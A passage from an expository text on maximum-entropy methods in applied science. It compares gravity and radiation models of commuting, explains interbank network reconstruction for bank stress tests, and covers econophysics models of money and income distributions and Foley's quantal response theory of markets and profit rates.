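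Their score is the share of commuters that the model and the census put in the same cells. With both totals fixed and an exponential decline, their gravity model is the same as Wilson's, because the balancing factors absorb the populations, except that they chose β to maximise the score. The radiation model with both totals fixed is also an entropy method, because balancing a table finds the table with the right totals that is closest to the original in relative entropy. The two models then differ only in their reference measure.

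The exponential gravity law did best overall at reproducing the flows, the pattern of connected zones and the distribution of distances, although it failed for long journeys. It matched about 45% of commuters when only their overall number was fixed, and about 65% when both sets of totals were fixed.

So the exact totals add about 20 points. The other 45 come from the populations and the fitted decline with distance, which is essential. In England and Wales, commuters used only 1.27 million of the 78 million possible pairs of wards. If all the wards were the same size and we ignored distance, MaxEnt would spread the commuters evenly over all pairs and match at most 1.6% of the commuters. The totals alone therefore predict little about commuting across a whole country, although they largely determined the prediction for the two-district city.

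The gravity law gets some help from being scored on the same census used to fit β, though one number can't do much to fit thousands of zones. Lenormand and colleagues also found that the best value of β depends only on the size of the zones, so a planner could predict β rather than fit it in a country with no commuting data.

Being fitted to the totals gives the gravity model a bigger advantage. *Limits of Predictability in Commuting Flows in the Absence of Data* (2014) counts 2N + 1 fitted parameters in a gravity model with N zones, and none in the radiation model. The two performed similarly across the western United States, but the gravity model did better within the San Francisco Bay Area, where jobs are spread over several business districts. A power law of distance also fitted these regions better than an exponential, so the right constraint on distance varies by region.

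Masucci, Serras and colleagues (2012), in *Gravity vs Radiation Models*, found that the original radiation model significantly underestimates commuting for large cities in England and Wales, because its formula assumes an infinitely large country. After correcting the formula, they still found the gravity model better overall, though the radiation model was competitive at large scales. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), the radiation model's main virtue is that it provides a simple framework for studying how commuting depends on factors such as income.

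Wilson's table is a good choice for a planner who has the totals and needs the cells, but it is less accurate as a description of how people commute. It puts about a third of commuters in the wrong cells, and its errors on long journeys are too systematic for random variation to explain.

### Interbank loans

In many stress tests, regulators suppose that one bank fails, work out what its lenders lose, and see whether any of them fail in turn. To do this, they need to know the loans between each pair of banks. When they know only each bank's total lending and borrowing, the standard method is to balance a table as above, with zeros on the diagonal because a bank doesn't lend to itself, and with no term for cost. In the resulting table, every bank that lends does so to every other bank that borrows.

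*Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2014) gives an example with seven banks, A to G, that use 14 of the 42 possible links. The MaxEnt estimate has 26 links. Bank D has lent one unit, all of it to A, but the estimate splits this into five loans of between 0.08 and 0.27.

We can run a small stress test on their example. Suppose each bank's capital is 40% of its interbank lending, bank B fails, and its lenders recover nothing. In the MaxEnt network every lender loses less than its capital, so no other bank fails. In the true network A and G fail immediately, their failure brings down C and D, and C's failure brings down E. Only F survives, because it hasn't lent to anyone.

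Spreading the loans can also exaggerate contagion. Suppose ten banks have equal total lending, and a failed bank owed 100 to just one of them. MaxEnt estimates that it owed 10 to each. If every lender has capital of 11, MaxEnt predicts no failures, but one bank fails. If every lender has capital of 9, MaxEnt predicts ten failures, but still only one bank fails.

This example also suggests that part of the error comes from how regulators use the estimate. A loan of 10 from each bank is a reasonable average if any of the ten might have made the whole loan. But exactly one bank fails in each of those ten possible networks. Contagion depends on whether a loss exceeds a bank's capital, so it is better to run the stress test on many possible networks and average the results. Averaging the networks first removes the large exposures that cause failures.

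The count behind the formula is also less suitable for loans than for journeys. Wilson's W treats each commuter as a separate unit, which is roughly right, but applied to loans it treats every euro as if the bank had placed it separately. *Filling in the Blanks* argues that MaxEnt is optimal only if nothing else is known about the network, and we know that real networks are sparse, because banks lend through relationships and most would find it too expensive to check the credit of every possible borrower. Regulators knew of this missing constraint beforehand, whereas Jaynes chose the 3–4 axis of Wolf's die after seeing the counts.

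### Tests against real loans

*Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) used the actual exposures of all Italian banks to compare contagion in the real network and the MaxEnt one. MaxEnt usually underestimated contagion, but it could also overestimate it, depending on the pattern of links, the banks' capital and how much lenders recovered from a failed borrower.

*Filling in the Blanks* reports a similar test on about 1,800 German banks and adds an alternative to MaxEnt, the minimum-density network, which uses the fewest links consistent with the totals. In the stress test, MaxEnt underestimated contagion and the minimum-density network overestimated it, though often by a smaller margin. The paper recommends using both to give a range for the true cost of contagion.

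That range is useful but may not contain the true value. In the seven-bank example, the minimum-density network has nine links. If B fails under the same assumptions as before, four other banks fail in that network, compared with none in the MaxEnt network and five in the actual one. D fails in the actual network but survives in the minimum-density network, where it lends only to F, which also survives.

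*The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest test, covering 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. Thirteen were interbank markets, and the rest included payment systems and credit derivatives. Because the data were confidential, researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own networks, giving every method just the totals, and shared only summary results.

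Four of the methods produced a single network. Two were MaxEnt and minimum density. A third drew loan sizes from a joint distribution fitted to the totals (a copula), then adjusted them so that the rows and columns added up to those totals. The fourth added links at random. The table gives the number of markets in which each method came first.

| Measure | MaxEnt | Copula | Minimum density | Random links | Tie or no result |
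|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which links exist (Hamming) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Loan sizes (cosine) | 18 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loan sizes (Jensen–Shannon) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ranking of banks by risk (DebtRank) | 7 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

MaxEnt never won the comparison on links, and it tied only in the three densest networks: Canada's six large banks, Korea's 18 banks and a network of lending between countries. At least 80% of the possible links exist in those markets, so filling in nearly every cell adds few false links. Only 1.1% exist among Italy's 535 banks.

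MaxEnt does much better on loan sizes. Large loans dominate the cosine measure, and MaxEnt is good at placing large sums between large lenders and large borrowers, even though it also produces thousands of small loans that don't exist. On the second measure of loan sizes, MaxEnt came first in only nine of the 25 markets, though *The missing links* calls it the clear winner.

DebtRank estimates how much interbank lending a bank's failure would put at risk. The copula method ranked banks by DebtRank most accurately, and MaxEnt came second. This seems to conflict with the Italian and German findings, but the comparison tested only the ranking, and a method could rank banks correctly while badly underestimating the losses. A regulator might reasonably use MaxEnt to decide which bank to inspect first, but using it to decide how much capital the system needs would be risky.

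### Fixing the number of links

An obvious way to avoid too many links is to constrain their number. Andrecut (2016), in *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion*, does something similar with an algorithm that builds a sparse network. In the paper's numerical tests, the sparse network gives more reliable estimates of systemic risk than the complete one.

One can also stay within MaxEnt by maximising the entropy of a distribution over whole networks. If we fix only the expected number of links, every possible link gets the same probability. If we also fix the expected number of borrowers and lenders each bank has, there is one multiplier for each bank as lender and one for each bank as borrower. The probability pᵢⱼ that i lends to j then satisfies

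pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) = xᵢyⱼ

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the exponentials of those multipliers. A regulator with only the totals doesn't know how many partners each bank has, so a common shortcut makes xᵢ proportional to total lending and yⱼ to total borrowing. That leaves one unknown, which the number of links determines. If a link forms, it carries the ordinary MaxEnt loan divided by the link's probability, and the totals are then right on average.

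In the seven-bank example, knowing that there are 14 links gives an 82% probability that A lends to B. If it does, the estimated loan is 2.53/0.82, or about 3.1, compared with a true loan of 3. The probability that D lends to A is 34%, with an estimated loan of 0.74 if it does, compared with a true loan of 1. The stress test can be run on many networks drawn from these probabilities, which avoids the mistake of averaging the networks first.

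*Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) reviews this family of methods. In a version by Giulio Cimini and colleagues, the probability of a link rises with a score for each bank. *The missing links* found that this version clearly performed best among methods that produce many networks. The study didn't rank it against methods that produce a single network, so we can't tell from the study how much the change improves on ordinary MaxEnt.

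*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) compares the systemic risk in observed networks with the risk expected from a MaxEnt network model based on banks' balance sheets. The two usually agree for the system as a whole, but they differ significantly in two turbulent periods, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers and after the European Central Bank's very long-term loans to banks in 2012. Individual banks are also typically more or less risky than the model predicts from their balance sheets, because of their position in the network. The model is therefore least reliable for a single bank or in the aftermath of a crisis, which is where regulators most need data on the actual loans.

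### Testing one network model against another

*Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald, 2025) provides a test of whether an extra constraint is worth having when the real network is known. An e-value is computed from the data, is never negative, and has an average of at most 1 if the simpler model, the one without the extra constraint, is true. Under that model it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 or more therefore rejects the simpler model at the 5% level.

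Suppose we divide the possible links into two groups, for example those between large banks and all the others. The simpler model fixes only the total number of links. The richer one fixes the number in each group, and if it is right, large banks may be more closely connected than the rest. When the constraints are exact, each model treats all the networks that satisfy them as equally likely, so the e-value comes from counting:

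E = (Ω₀/Ω₁) × (W₁/W₀)

Here Ω₀ and Ω₁ are the numbers of networks that fit the observed counts under the simpler and the richer model. W₁ is the probability of those counts under the richer model's prior, and W₀ is the probability of the observed total under the same prior.

With ten possible links in each group and ten actual links in all, Ω₀ is 184,756. If nine of the links are in the first group and one is in the second, Ω₁ is 10 × 10 = 100. Suppose the richer model gives equal probability to every number of links from zero to ten in each group. Ten links can be split between the groups in 11 ways, so W₁/W₀ is 1/11, and the e-value is 168.

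| Links in first group | Links in second group | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 168 |

An even split gives a value below 1, which penalises the richer model for unneeded flexibility. In large samples, this penalty grows like that of the Bayesian information criterion.

E-values from independent sets of data can be multiplied, even if someone decided to collect the second set after seeing the first. Ordinary significance tests need a correction for that decision. Two markets that each split eight to two would give 8.3 × 8.3, or about 69, which is enough to reject the simpler model, although neither market is enough alone. Two successive quarters from the same banks wouldn't count as independent, because lending relationships persist.

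Most MaxEnt network models fix the number of links only on average. Giuffrida and colleagues prove that an e-value computed for exact constraints is also valid for these models. Their simulations suggest it is also close to the best possible test, unless the groups are very small. That exception matters when each bank has its own constraint, because there are then as many groups as banks.

They tested the method on simulated data, and it has not yet been applied to loans. Whoever uses it should choose the groups before looking at the links, as with the constraints on the die. The test also requires a record of who lent to whom, which a regulator with only the totals doesn't have. Such a regulator could still adopt the constraints that pass the test in countries with full credit registers.

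## Money and income

Some physicists have claimed that trade itself pushes the distribution of money towards maximum entropy. This is a bolder claim than planners and regulators make when they use MaxEnt to estimate cells of a table that they can't observe. In *Statistical mechanics of money*, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) started from the fact that ordinary people and firms can only pass money on, not make it. A payment leaves the combined balance of the two parties unchanged, just as a collision between two gas molecules leaves their combined energy unchanged. In a closed economy with a constant number of people, the average balance therefore stays constant, and the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average is the exponential. They predicted that money would settle into that distribution whatever people were buying and selling.

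### Equally probable ways to share money

They also gave a shorter derivation. If we divide an economy into two parts, the amounts of money add while the probabilities multiply, so P(m₁ + m₂) = P(m₁)P(m₂), and only an exponential function satisfies this. Yakovenko (2016), in *Monetary economics from econophysics perspective*, recalls being stunned as a student that such a general result came "seemingly from nothing". But the equation contains the assumption that the probability of two balances depends only on their sum, which amounts to treating every way of sharing out the money as equally probable.

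Suppose ten people share ten tokens. The tokens can be divided in 92,378 ways, and a given person has no tokens in 43,758 of them, one in 24,310 and two in 12,870. If all the ways are equally probable, the person has none with probability 47%, one with probability 26% and two with probability 14%. As the population grows with the same average, each probability approaches half the one before. This is the form the exponential distribution takes when money comes in whole tokens.

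Whether all arrangements of the money are equally probable depends on how people trade. Suppose two people meet at random and toss a coin, and the loser pays the winner one token if the loser has any. Then any step from one arrangement to another is as likely as the step back, a property physicists call time-reversal symmetry. In the long run, all arrangements are therefore equally common.

### Which trading rules give an exponential

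Drăgulescu and Yakovenko simulated such economies on a computer. Everyone started with the same amount of money. The program repeatedly picked two people, chose one at random as the loser, and moved some money to the winner, cancelling the payment if the loser couldn't afford it. The distribution of money first spread out evenly on both sides, then piled up at zero and became exponential. Its entropy rose and levelled off at the maximum. When people exchanged only one unit at a time, the simulation reached the same distribution but took more than 500 times as long.

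The result also survived some added realism. In one version, people took turns at being a firm, which borrowed capital, hired workers, sold its product and repaid the loan with interest. In another, people with an average of 1,000 units each could go up to 800 into debt. Balances were still exponential but now started at −800, which made the distribution wider. Other changes to the rules did break it:

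| Trading rule | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|
| A small fixed sum | Exponential |
| A random fraction of the pair's average money | Exponential |
| A random sum, but always in the same direction between any two people | Exponential |
| A fixed fraction of the loser's money, such as a third | Few people near zero |
| Everyone keeps part of their money and trades the rest | Few people near zero |
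| A tax on every payment, shared out equally | Few people near zero |
| Anyone who runs out of money leaves | Never settles |

The difference between paying a fixed sum and paying a percentage explains several of these rows. If you pay me 5 dollars and I later pay you 5 dollars, we each have what we started with. But if we each start with 100 dollars and you pay me 5% of your money, you have 95 and I have 105. When I then pay you 5% of mine, you receive 5.25 and end up with 100.25. The second payment doesn't undo the first, so the argument for equal probabilities fails even though the total never changed. Yakovenko accepts that a constant total is not enough by itself to produce an exponential distribution.

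Later models lead to the same conclusion. Lin and Cui (2025), in *Kinetic modelling of economic markets with individual and collective transactions*, found that their simulated economy moves further from the exponential distribution as people save more. Luo, MacKay and Chater (2026), in *Towards macroeconomic analysis without microfoundations*, simulated pairs of people who pool their money and goods and then divide them at random, with divisions that both find useful being more likely. If usefulness doesn't depend on money, the distribution of money is exponential. If usefulness rises in proportion to the money each person ends up with, the density is proportional to x exp(−2x/μ), where x is a person's money and μ is the average. Clinic visits had the same distribution when each visit had two parts. In both economies, the total stays fixed and trade increases an entropy. They differ in their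 reference measure, which here comes from what people want.

A simulation shows what follows from a rule, but finding out which rule people actually follow requires separate evidence. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko thought their results would apply best to "a closed community of gamblers". They did not claim that real economies were in equilibrium, but offered the exponential distribution as a reference point for them.

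### What an exponential predicts

An exponential distribution predicts the same proportions whatever the average is. About 63% of people are below the average, and the median is 69% of it. The poorest share p of the population holds a share p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) of the total, so the poorer half holds 15% and the richest 1% holds 5.6%.

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the mean. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. For an exponential distribution it is exactly 0.5. However much the poorer person has, the richer one's surplus follows the same exponential distribution, so the average gap equals the mean.

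### Income in the United States

The evidence on these predictions about money comes from income data. According to Yakovenko, a referee rejected the original paper, arguing that economic distributions had been known to follow power laws since Vilfredo Pareto's work in the 1890s. Yakovenko and Drăgulescu then looked for data. They found none on how much money people hold, but government agencies had plenty on how much people earn.

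If incomes follow an exponential distribution, the logarithm of the share of people above each income forms a straight line when plotted against income. US census data fit such a line. Tax data, which reach much higher incomes, fit a straight line for most people and a power law at the top. *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (Yakovenko, 2012) puts about 97% of the population in the exponential part and about 3% in the power-law part. *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution* (Ludwig and Yakovenko, 2021) traces the pattern through 36 years of data, over which the power-law group grew from less than 1% of the population to about 4%.

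*Statistical Physics Perspective on Economic Inequality* (Yakovenko, 2023) gives the shares of income in 2018. The poorer half received 12%, not far below the 15% expected under a purely exponential distribution, but the richest 1% received 21%, nearly four times the expected share. Three numbers describe the whole income distribution well: the average income in the lower, exponential part, the exponent of the power law that describes the highest incomes, and the income at which the two parts meet.

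The two-group picture also gives a formula for the Gini coefficient. If a tiny upper group receives a share f of all income and everyone else's incomes follow an exponential distribution, the Gini is (1 + f)/2, or 0.6 when f is 0.2. This formula has closely matched the US figures since 1995, with f peaking during the dot-com and housing bubbles. The match shows that the Gini among the other 96% or more has stayed near 0.5, but distributions other than the exponential can also have that value.

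To explain both parts of the curve, Yakovenko and colleagues used a model of one person's income r changing at random. Let A be its average rate of decline and B the size of its random fluctuations. The distribution P stops changing when

A P + d(BP)/dr = 0

If the changes are amounts that don't depend on current income, A and B are constants and P is an exponential, proportional to exp(−Ar/B). If they are percentages of current income, A is ar and B is br², with a and b constant, and P is a power law, proportional to r^(−2−a/b). When both kinds of change happen, the amounts matter most at low incomes and the percentages at high ones.

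This account of the two groups is plausible, but it uses neither entropy nor a constant total. Income has no constant total, so following one person at a time isn't a flaw here. In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had called that approach fundamentally flawed in studies of wealth because it leaves out the constant total. The account bears out Korbel's warning that an exponential distribution need not come from maximising entropy.

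### Sixty-seven countries

The broadest survey is *Exponential Structure of Income Inequality* by Tao, Wu and colleagues (2016), which covers household income in 67 countries. They plotted the logarithm of the share of people above each income and removed high incomes until the rest came as close as possible to a straight line. Then they extended the line to the income at which it reaches 100% of the population, removed all incomes below that, and fitted the line again. R², the usual measure of fit, was close to 0.99 for almost every country. For British taxpayers, it was above 0.998 in all 14 tax years studied, after the bottom 3–7% and the top 5–7% were removed.

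A high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because cumulative curves are smooth and any smooth curve is nearly straight over part of its length. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of income is normal. If its standard deviation is 0.7, the same regression on every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th gives an R² of 0.9986, as good as several of the British fits. The share of people below the average doesn't separate the two distributions either, since it is 64% for this log-normal and 63% for an exponential. Schneider (2015), in *Revisiting the thermal and superthermal two-class distribution of incomes*, criticizes the American evidence on similar grounds. The graphs don't show that an exponential with a power-law tail fits better than reasonable alternatives.

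Tao and colleagues defend the trimming as a way of separating a signal from other data. They point out that it removes few people, and that for Britain the estimate of μ hardly changes if they drop only the top three groups. That is reassuring about the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the exponential fits better than another curve.

Their exponential also starts at μ rather than zero, which lowers the Gini it predicts. If incomes exceed μ by θ on average, the Gini is 1/[2(1 + μ/θ)], which equals 0.5 only when μ is zero. For Britain in 2013–14, μ was £9,906 and θ was £13,930, so the fitted curve has a Gini of 0.29. The straight lines in 67 countries therefore do not support a Gini of 0.5.

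To give μ an economic meaning, Tao and colleagues compared it with unemployment benefits in 26 European countries over four years and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.90. But they measured both in euros, and both would probably be higher in richer countries whatever the shape of the distribution.

They also tried to answer the complaint that the physicists' theory had no basis in economics. They argue that the standard model of competitive markets allows many divisions of national income, and that the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires us to treat all of them as equally probable. In their example, two people share 2 dollars and can end up with 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, so an unequal result has a probability of 2/3.

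Yet tossing a coin for each dollar is just as fair. Each person still expects 1 dollar, but an unequal result now has a probability of only 1/2. When a large population shares an average of 100 dollars each in this way, about 95% of people end up with between 80 and 120 dollars, which is far from an exponential distribution. Fairness between people doesn't determine which possibilities to weigh equally, and the result depends on that choice, as it did with the areas on Judy Benjamin's map.

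### One population, three constraints

Even with uniform starting weights, the maximum entropy distribution depends on which average we fix. Fixing the average income gives an exponential distribution, and fixing the average logarithm of income gives a power law. For incomes above some minimum x₀, the power law is Pareto's distribution, in which the share of people above x is (x₀/x)^α, and α is 1 divided by the average of log(x/x₀). Fixing both the mean and the variance of the logarithm gives the log-normal distribution, whose density is the exponential of a quadratic in log x.

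Suppose a country's lowest income is 10,000 and its average is 30,000. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of 23,000, and their standard deviation is 0.73. Three analysts could each take different facts from this list and apply MaxEnt correctly:

| What the analyst fixes | Distribution | Below 30,000 | Above 60,000 | Above 300,000, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Exponential | 63% | 13.5% | 45 |
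| Minimum and mean logarithm | Pareto | 73% | 11.6% | 16,900 |
| Mean and variance of logarithm | Log-normal | 64% | 9.4% | 210 |

The three predictions are fairly similar for most people but differ by a factor of several hundred for the rich. All three analysts maximised entropy, so if one prediction fitted the data well, that would support the choice of constraint more than the principle. Fixing both the mean and the mean logarithm would give a fourth curve, the gamma distribution, which has the same general shape as the results of the simulations with saving. Economists have used all four curves for incomes, so Shalizi's objection that a suitable constraint can produce any density matters in practice.

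Changing the entropy can also change the curve. In *Wealth Thermalization Hypothesis*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2025) fix total wealth and the number of people, as the exponential argument does, but propose the Rayleigh–Jeans distribution, which comes from the physics of waves.

Justifying one constraint over another requires evidence about the process. A constant total of money would support a constraint on the mean, and proportional gains and losses would support one on the logarithm.

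### An online market

The ideal test would give real people equal amounts of money and let them trade in a closed market. *Experimental evidence for the interplay between individual wealth and transaction network* (Tseng, Li and Wang, 2010) reports a test close to this, in which volunteers used a website to trade contracts on the 2008 presidential election in Taiwan. The market ran for 97 days, and its 2,095 participants made 16,936 transactions.

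Each account began with up to 10,000 units of virtual money. The site offered three contracts, one for each of the two candidates and one for invalid ballots. Each contract paid one unit for each percentage point of the vote, so the payouts were 58, 41 and 1. Traders could buy a set of all three from the site for 100, the same amount the set would pay. The site charged no fees and paid no interest, so trading moved money between accounts without adding to the total. The ten richest traders won real prizes of up to 10,000 Taiwan dollars (about 320 US dollars).

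The final distribution of wealth was log-normal below the average of 2,342 units and followed a power law above it, with an exponent α of 0.65, so it wasn't exponential. In real economies the exponent is usually between 1 and 2, so this tail was unusually heavy. The richest trader had 115,353 units, or 49 times the average. If wealth had been exponentially distributed, we would expect the richest of 2,095 people to have about eight times the average.

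That result counts against the idea that trade with a constant total is enough. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about random payments of fixed sums, because these traders chose how much to stake, and those with more money could stake more. Awarding prizes only to the top ten also encouraged large gambles, and the average participant took part in only about 16 transactions, which may be too few to reach an equilibrium. The average wealth was 2,342, but it would have been 10,000 if everyone had started with 10,000, so either the starting amounts varied or the published measure of wealth leaves something out.

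Data from *Pardus*, a multiplayer online game with its own economy, came closer to the physicists' picture. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (2014) used records of every player's wealth and actions over almost a decade. The wealth distribution was approximately exponential at the low end and followed a power law at the high end, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. But how quickly players grew richer depended on when they had joined, so unlike the molecules of a gas, they weren't interchangeable.

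### The economists' objections

Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, four economists sympathetic to the physicists' project, set out their doubts about it in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006). Their main objection to the exchange models was that income in an industrial economy is "most definitely not conserved". Production creates income, so models in which people only exchange can't realistically describe where it comes from. The physicist McCauley, in *Response to worrying trends in econophysics*, agreed with much of the paper but not with all of its criticisms or its proposed remedy. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016), Ormerod wrote that the field had added important knowledge, but that its use of statistics was still weak and its awareness of the economics literature poor.

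Yakovenko replies that the purpose of money is to record what people have contributed, and that it couldn't do this if they could make it themselves. When a bank lends, it creates a deposit and an equal debt, so the total stays the same if we count debts as negative money. Central banks do add money, but Yakovenko and Rosser (2009), in *Colloquium*, compare this to heating a kettle slowly, where the water has a definite temperature at every moment even as that temperature rises.

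This seems a reasonable defence of the original model, provided that new money arrives slowly, but it doesn't answer the objection about income. Tao and colleagues use national income as their total, but any list of incomes can be added up afterwards, and such a total doesn't limit what people can earn. Yakovenko (2012) finds a better argument about wages in Duncan Foley's theory of markets, where the limit comes from what firms can spend. The prediction that started this research, about how much money people hold, remains untested for lack of data. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had expected this difficulty, because official statistics don't define money as their theory requires.

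### A forecast made in advance

The physicists made one prediction before the data existed. In 2013, Lawrence, Liu and Yakovenko studied energy use and carbon dioxide emissions per person around the world from 1980 to 2010. Inequality between countries fell throughout this period, and the Lorenz curve approached that of an exponential distribution. They argued that globalisation was mixing the world's economies, and predicted that the Gini coefficient would soon level off at 0.5. Yakovenko (2023) reports that emissions data for 2011–2017 agree with this prediction.

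This prediction deserves more weight than another good fit, because the authors specified both the distribution and its Gini coefficient beforehand, and a simple extrapolation of the trend would have been wrong. But seven years is a short time, and a Gini coefficient of 0.5 doesn't identify an exponential distribution. A log-normal whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.95 has the same coefficient. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, since Yakovenko attributes the disappearance of the gap between rich and poor countries largely to China, whose emissions per person rose to the middle of the range. If globalisation is holding the world near maximum entropy, the coefficient should stay near 0.5 as emissions per person rise in India and other large countries.

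## Company profit rates

Profits, like incomes, have no fixed total, so economists who apply MaxEnt to them take their constraints from competition. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that capital moves into trades with high profits and lowers profits there, until every trade earns about the same. Actual companies never reach equal profit rates, so several economists look for a stable distribution of rates around the average, some building on Duncan Foley's theory of markets.

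### A market without a single price

Foley (1994), in *A Statistical Equilibrium Theory of Markets*, predicts a distribution of trades, whereas in the standard theory supply and demand determine one price and everyone who wants to trade at that price does. Each trader has an offer set, a finite list of acceptable transactions. Statistical equilibrium is the distribution of traders over transactions that can come about in the most ways, provided that total purchases of each good equal total sales. Foley calls the multiplier on each good's constraint the good's entropy price. The number of traders who make a transaction falls exponentially with the transaction's cost at these prices.

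Suppose there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers of some item. Every buyer would pay 4, 5 or 6, every seller would accept 5, 6 or 7, and anyone may go without trading. Maximising entropy gives these shares:

| Price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | No trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 8.3% | 19.0% | 43.8% | – | 28.9% |
| Sellers | – | 43.8% | 19.0% | 8.3% | 28.9% |

The average price is 5.50 on both sides. Everyone could trade at a single price of 5.50 without loss, but here 29% of the traders on each side don't trade. Foley found more generally that statistical equilibrium is close to efficient but not fully efficient. Because the theory requires only the totals to balance, far more buyers pay 6 than sellers receive 6. That could happen where dealers stand between the two sides, but not where a buyer and a seller bargain directly.

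*Thermodynamic Formalism* (2026) gives economic equilibrium a different probabilistic basis, the theory of large deviations, which includes Sanov's theorem. When an observed equilibrium is far from the one a model predicts, the theory treats it as a rare outcome. The resulting mathematics again resembles statistical mechanics.

### Quantal response

Foley later applied entropy to individual choices. If people always took the option they preferred, a tiny change in price could switch them from never buying to always buying. The psychologist Duncan Luce found that people's choices vary when two options are close in value, and that the frequency of each choice follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Economists call this quantal response.

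Foley (2020), in *Information theory and behavior*, derives the curve by supposing that people maximise their expected payoff but can't make their behaviour perfectly predictable. Let fₖ be the probability of action k and uₖ its payoff, and suppose that the entropy of the choice must be at least H₀. With multipliers λ and T, the quantity to maximise is

L = Σ fₖuₖ − λ(Σ fₖ − 1) + T(−Σ fₖ log fₖ − H₀)

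Setting the derivative with respect to fₖ to zero gives

uₖ − λ − T(log fₖ + 1) = 0

so fₖ is proportional to exp(uₖ/T). With two actions,

f₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)/T))

Foley calls T the behaviour temperature. It has the same units as the payoff and measures how large a difference in payoff has to be before it reliably affects the choice. Someone picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if its advantage equals T, and 90% of the time if its advantage is 2.2 times T. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the better action approaches 100%.

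An outside observer who maximises the entropy of the choice, given a minimum expected payoff, arrives at the same formula. T can therefore describe a limit on either the person's precision or the observer's knowledge. Luce derived the curve in a third way, by assuming that people's uncertainty about their payoffs has a particular distribution. We can't tell from an S-shaped curve in the data which derivation is right.

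Foley uses the temperature, T, to show how people who have been given a coffee mug could ask more for it than others offer to pay, even if everyone values it equally. Psychologists usually explain this well-known experimental result by saying that owning the mug makes it more valuable to its owner. In Foley's account, if everyone values the mug at $5, T is 50 cents, and people name the price at which they would trade nine times in ten, buyers will say $3.90 and sellers $6.10. This explanation is simple, though it assumes people have such a threshold in mind when they answer.

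### Games with imperfect players

In a game, each player's payoffs depend on what the others do. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012), in *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, begin with a player who faces a machine that picks its moves with fixed probabilities. They assume that the player is skilful enough to reach some expected payoff, though not necessarily the best one. Maximising the entropy of the player's choice under that constraint gives

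qᵢ(x) = exp(βᵢE(uᵢ|x)) / Σᵧ exp(βᵢE(uᵢ|y))

where qᵢ(x) is the probability that player i chooses move x, and E(uᵢ|x) is the expected payoff of that move. The multiplier βᵢ is the inverse of the player's temperature. Wolpert and colleagues then assume that the player would behave in the same way if people produced those probabilities, so the equation must hold for all the players at once. It always has a solution, which game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium, and it may have several.

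Suppose two companies each choose between an old technical standard and a new one. They earn 2 each if both choose the new one, 1 each if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. With β at 5, there are two stable solutions. In one, each company chooses the new standard more than 99.9% of the time, and in the other, each chooses it less than 1% of the time. An 80% tax on the payoffs has the same effect as reducing β to 1, which leaves only one solution, with the new standard chosen 80% of the time. If the government then removes the tax gradually, the companies stay with the new standard. Wolpert and colleagues show that temporary taxes can move players to a better equilibrium in this way.

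They offer the formula as a rule for a scientist predicting a game from outside, and say explicitly that it isn't a model of human behaviour. They use MaxEnt as a norm, so a failed prediction would suggest a missing constraint. Economists who fit the same formula to companies usually make stronger claims for it.

### Entry, exit and profit

An economy has too many companies for each to study every rival, so Scharfenaker and Foley (2017), in *Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium in Economic Interactions*, let companies respond only to profit rates. Let x be the profit rate, measured as revenue less operating costs, divided by total assets. The probability that a company moves capital into a market rather than out of it follows the quantal response curve:

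P(enter|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − μ)/T))

Here μ is the profit rate at which entry and exit are equally likely.

Companies tend to enter where profits are high, but their entry raises output and lowers prices, while exit does the opposite. This feedback limits how far profits in the markets they enter can exceed profits in the markets they leave. The model represents it as

P(enter)E(x|enter) − P(exit)E(x|exit) ≤ δ

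with a smaller δ for stronger competition. Since P(enter|x) − P(exit|x) equals tanh((x − μ)/2T), the constraint becomes

∫ tanh((x − μ)/2T) x f(x) dx ≤ δ

where f is the distribution of profit rates. The average profit rate is a further constraint.

Scharfenaker and Foley then maximise the joint entropy of profit rates and decisions. It is the entropy of f plus the average entropy of the decision at each profit rate:

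H = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx + ∫ f(x) h(x) dx

The function h(x) equals log 2 at μ, where the decision is a coin toss, and falls towards zero where one decision is nearly certain. With multipliers γ for the average and β for the feedback, the solution is

f(x) = exp(h(x) − γx − β tanh((x − μ)/2T) x) / Z

The factor exp(h(x)) works like a reference measure, giving up to twice as much weight to profit rates at which companies are undecided.

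For an example, take x as the deviation from the average in percentage points, with μ and γ at zero, T at 2 points and β at 1/6:

| Points above average | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entry | 50% | 92% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Frequency relative to the average | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

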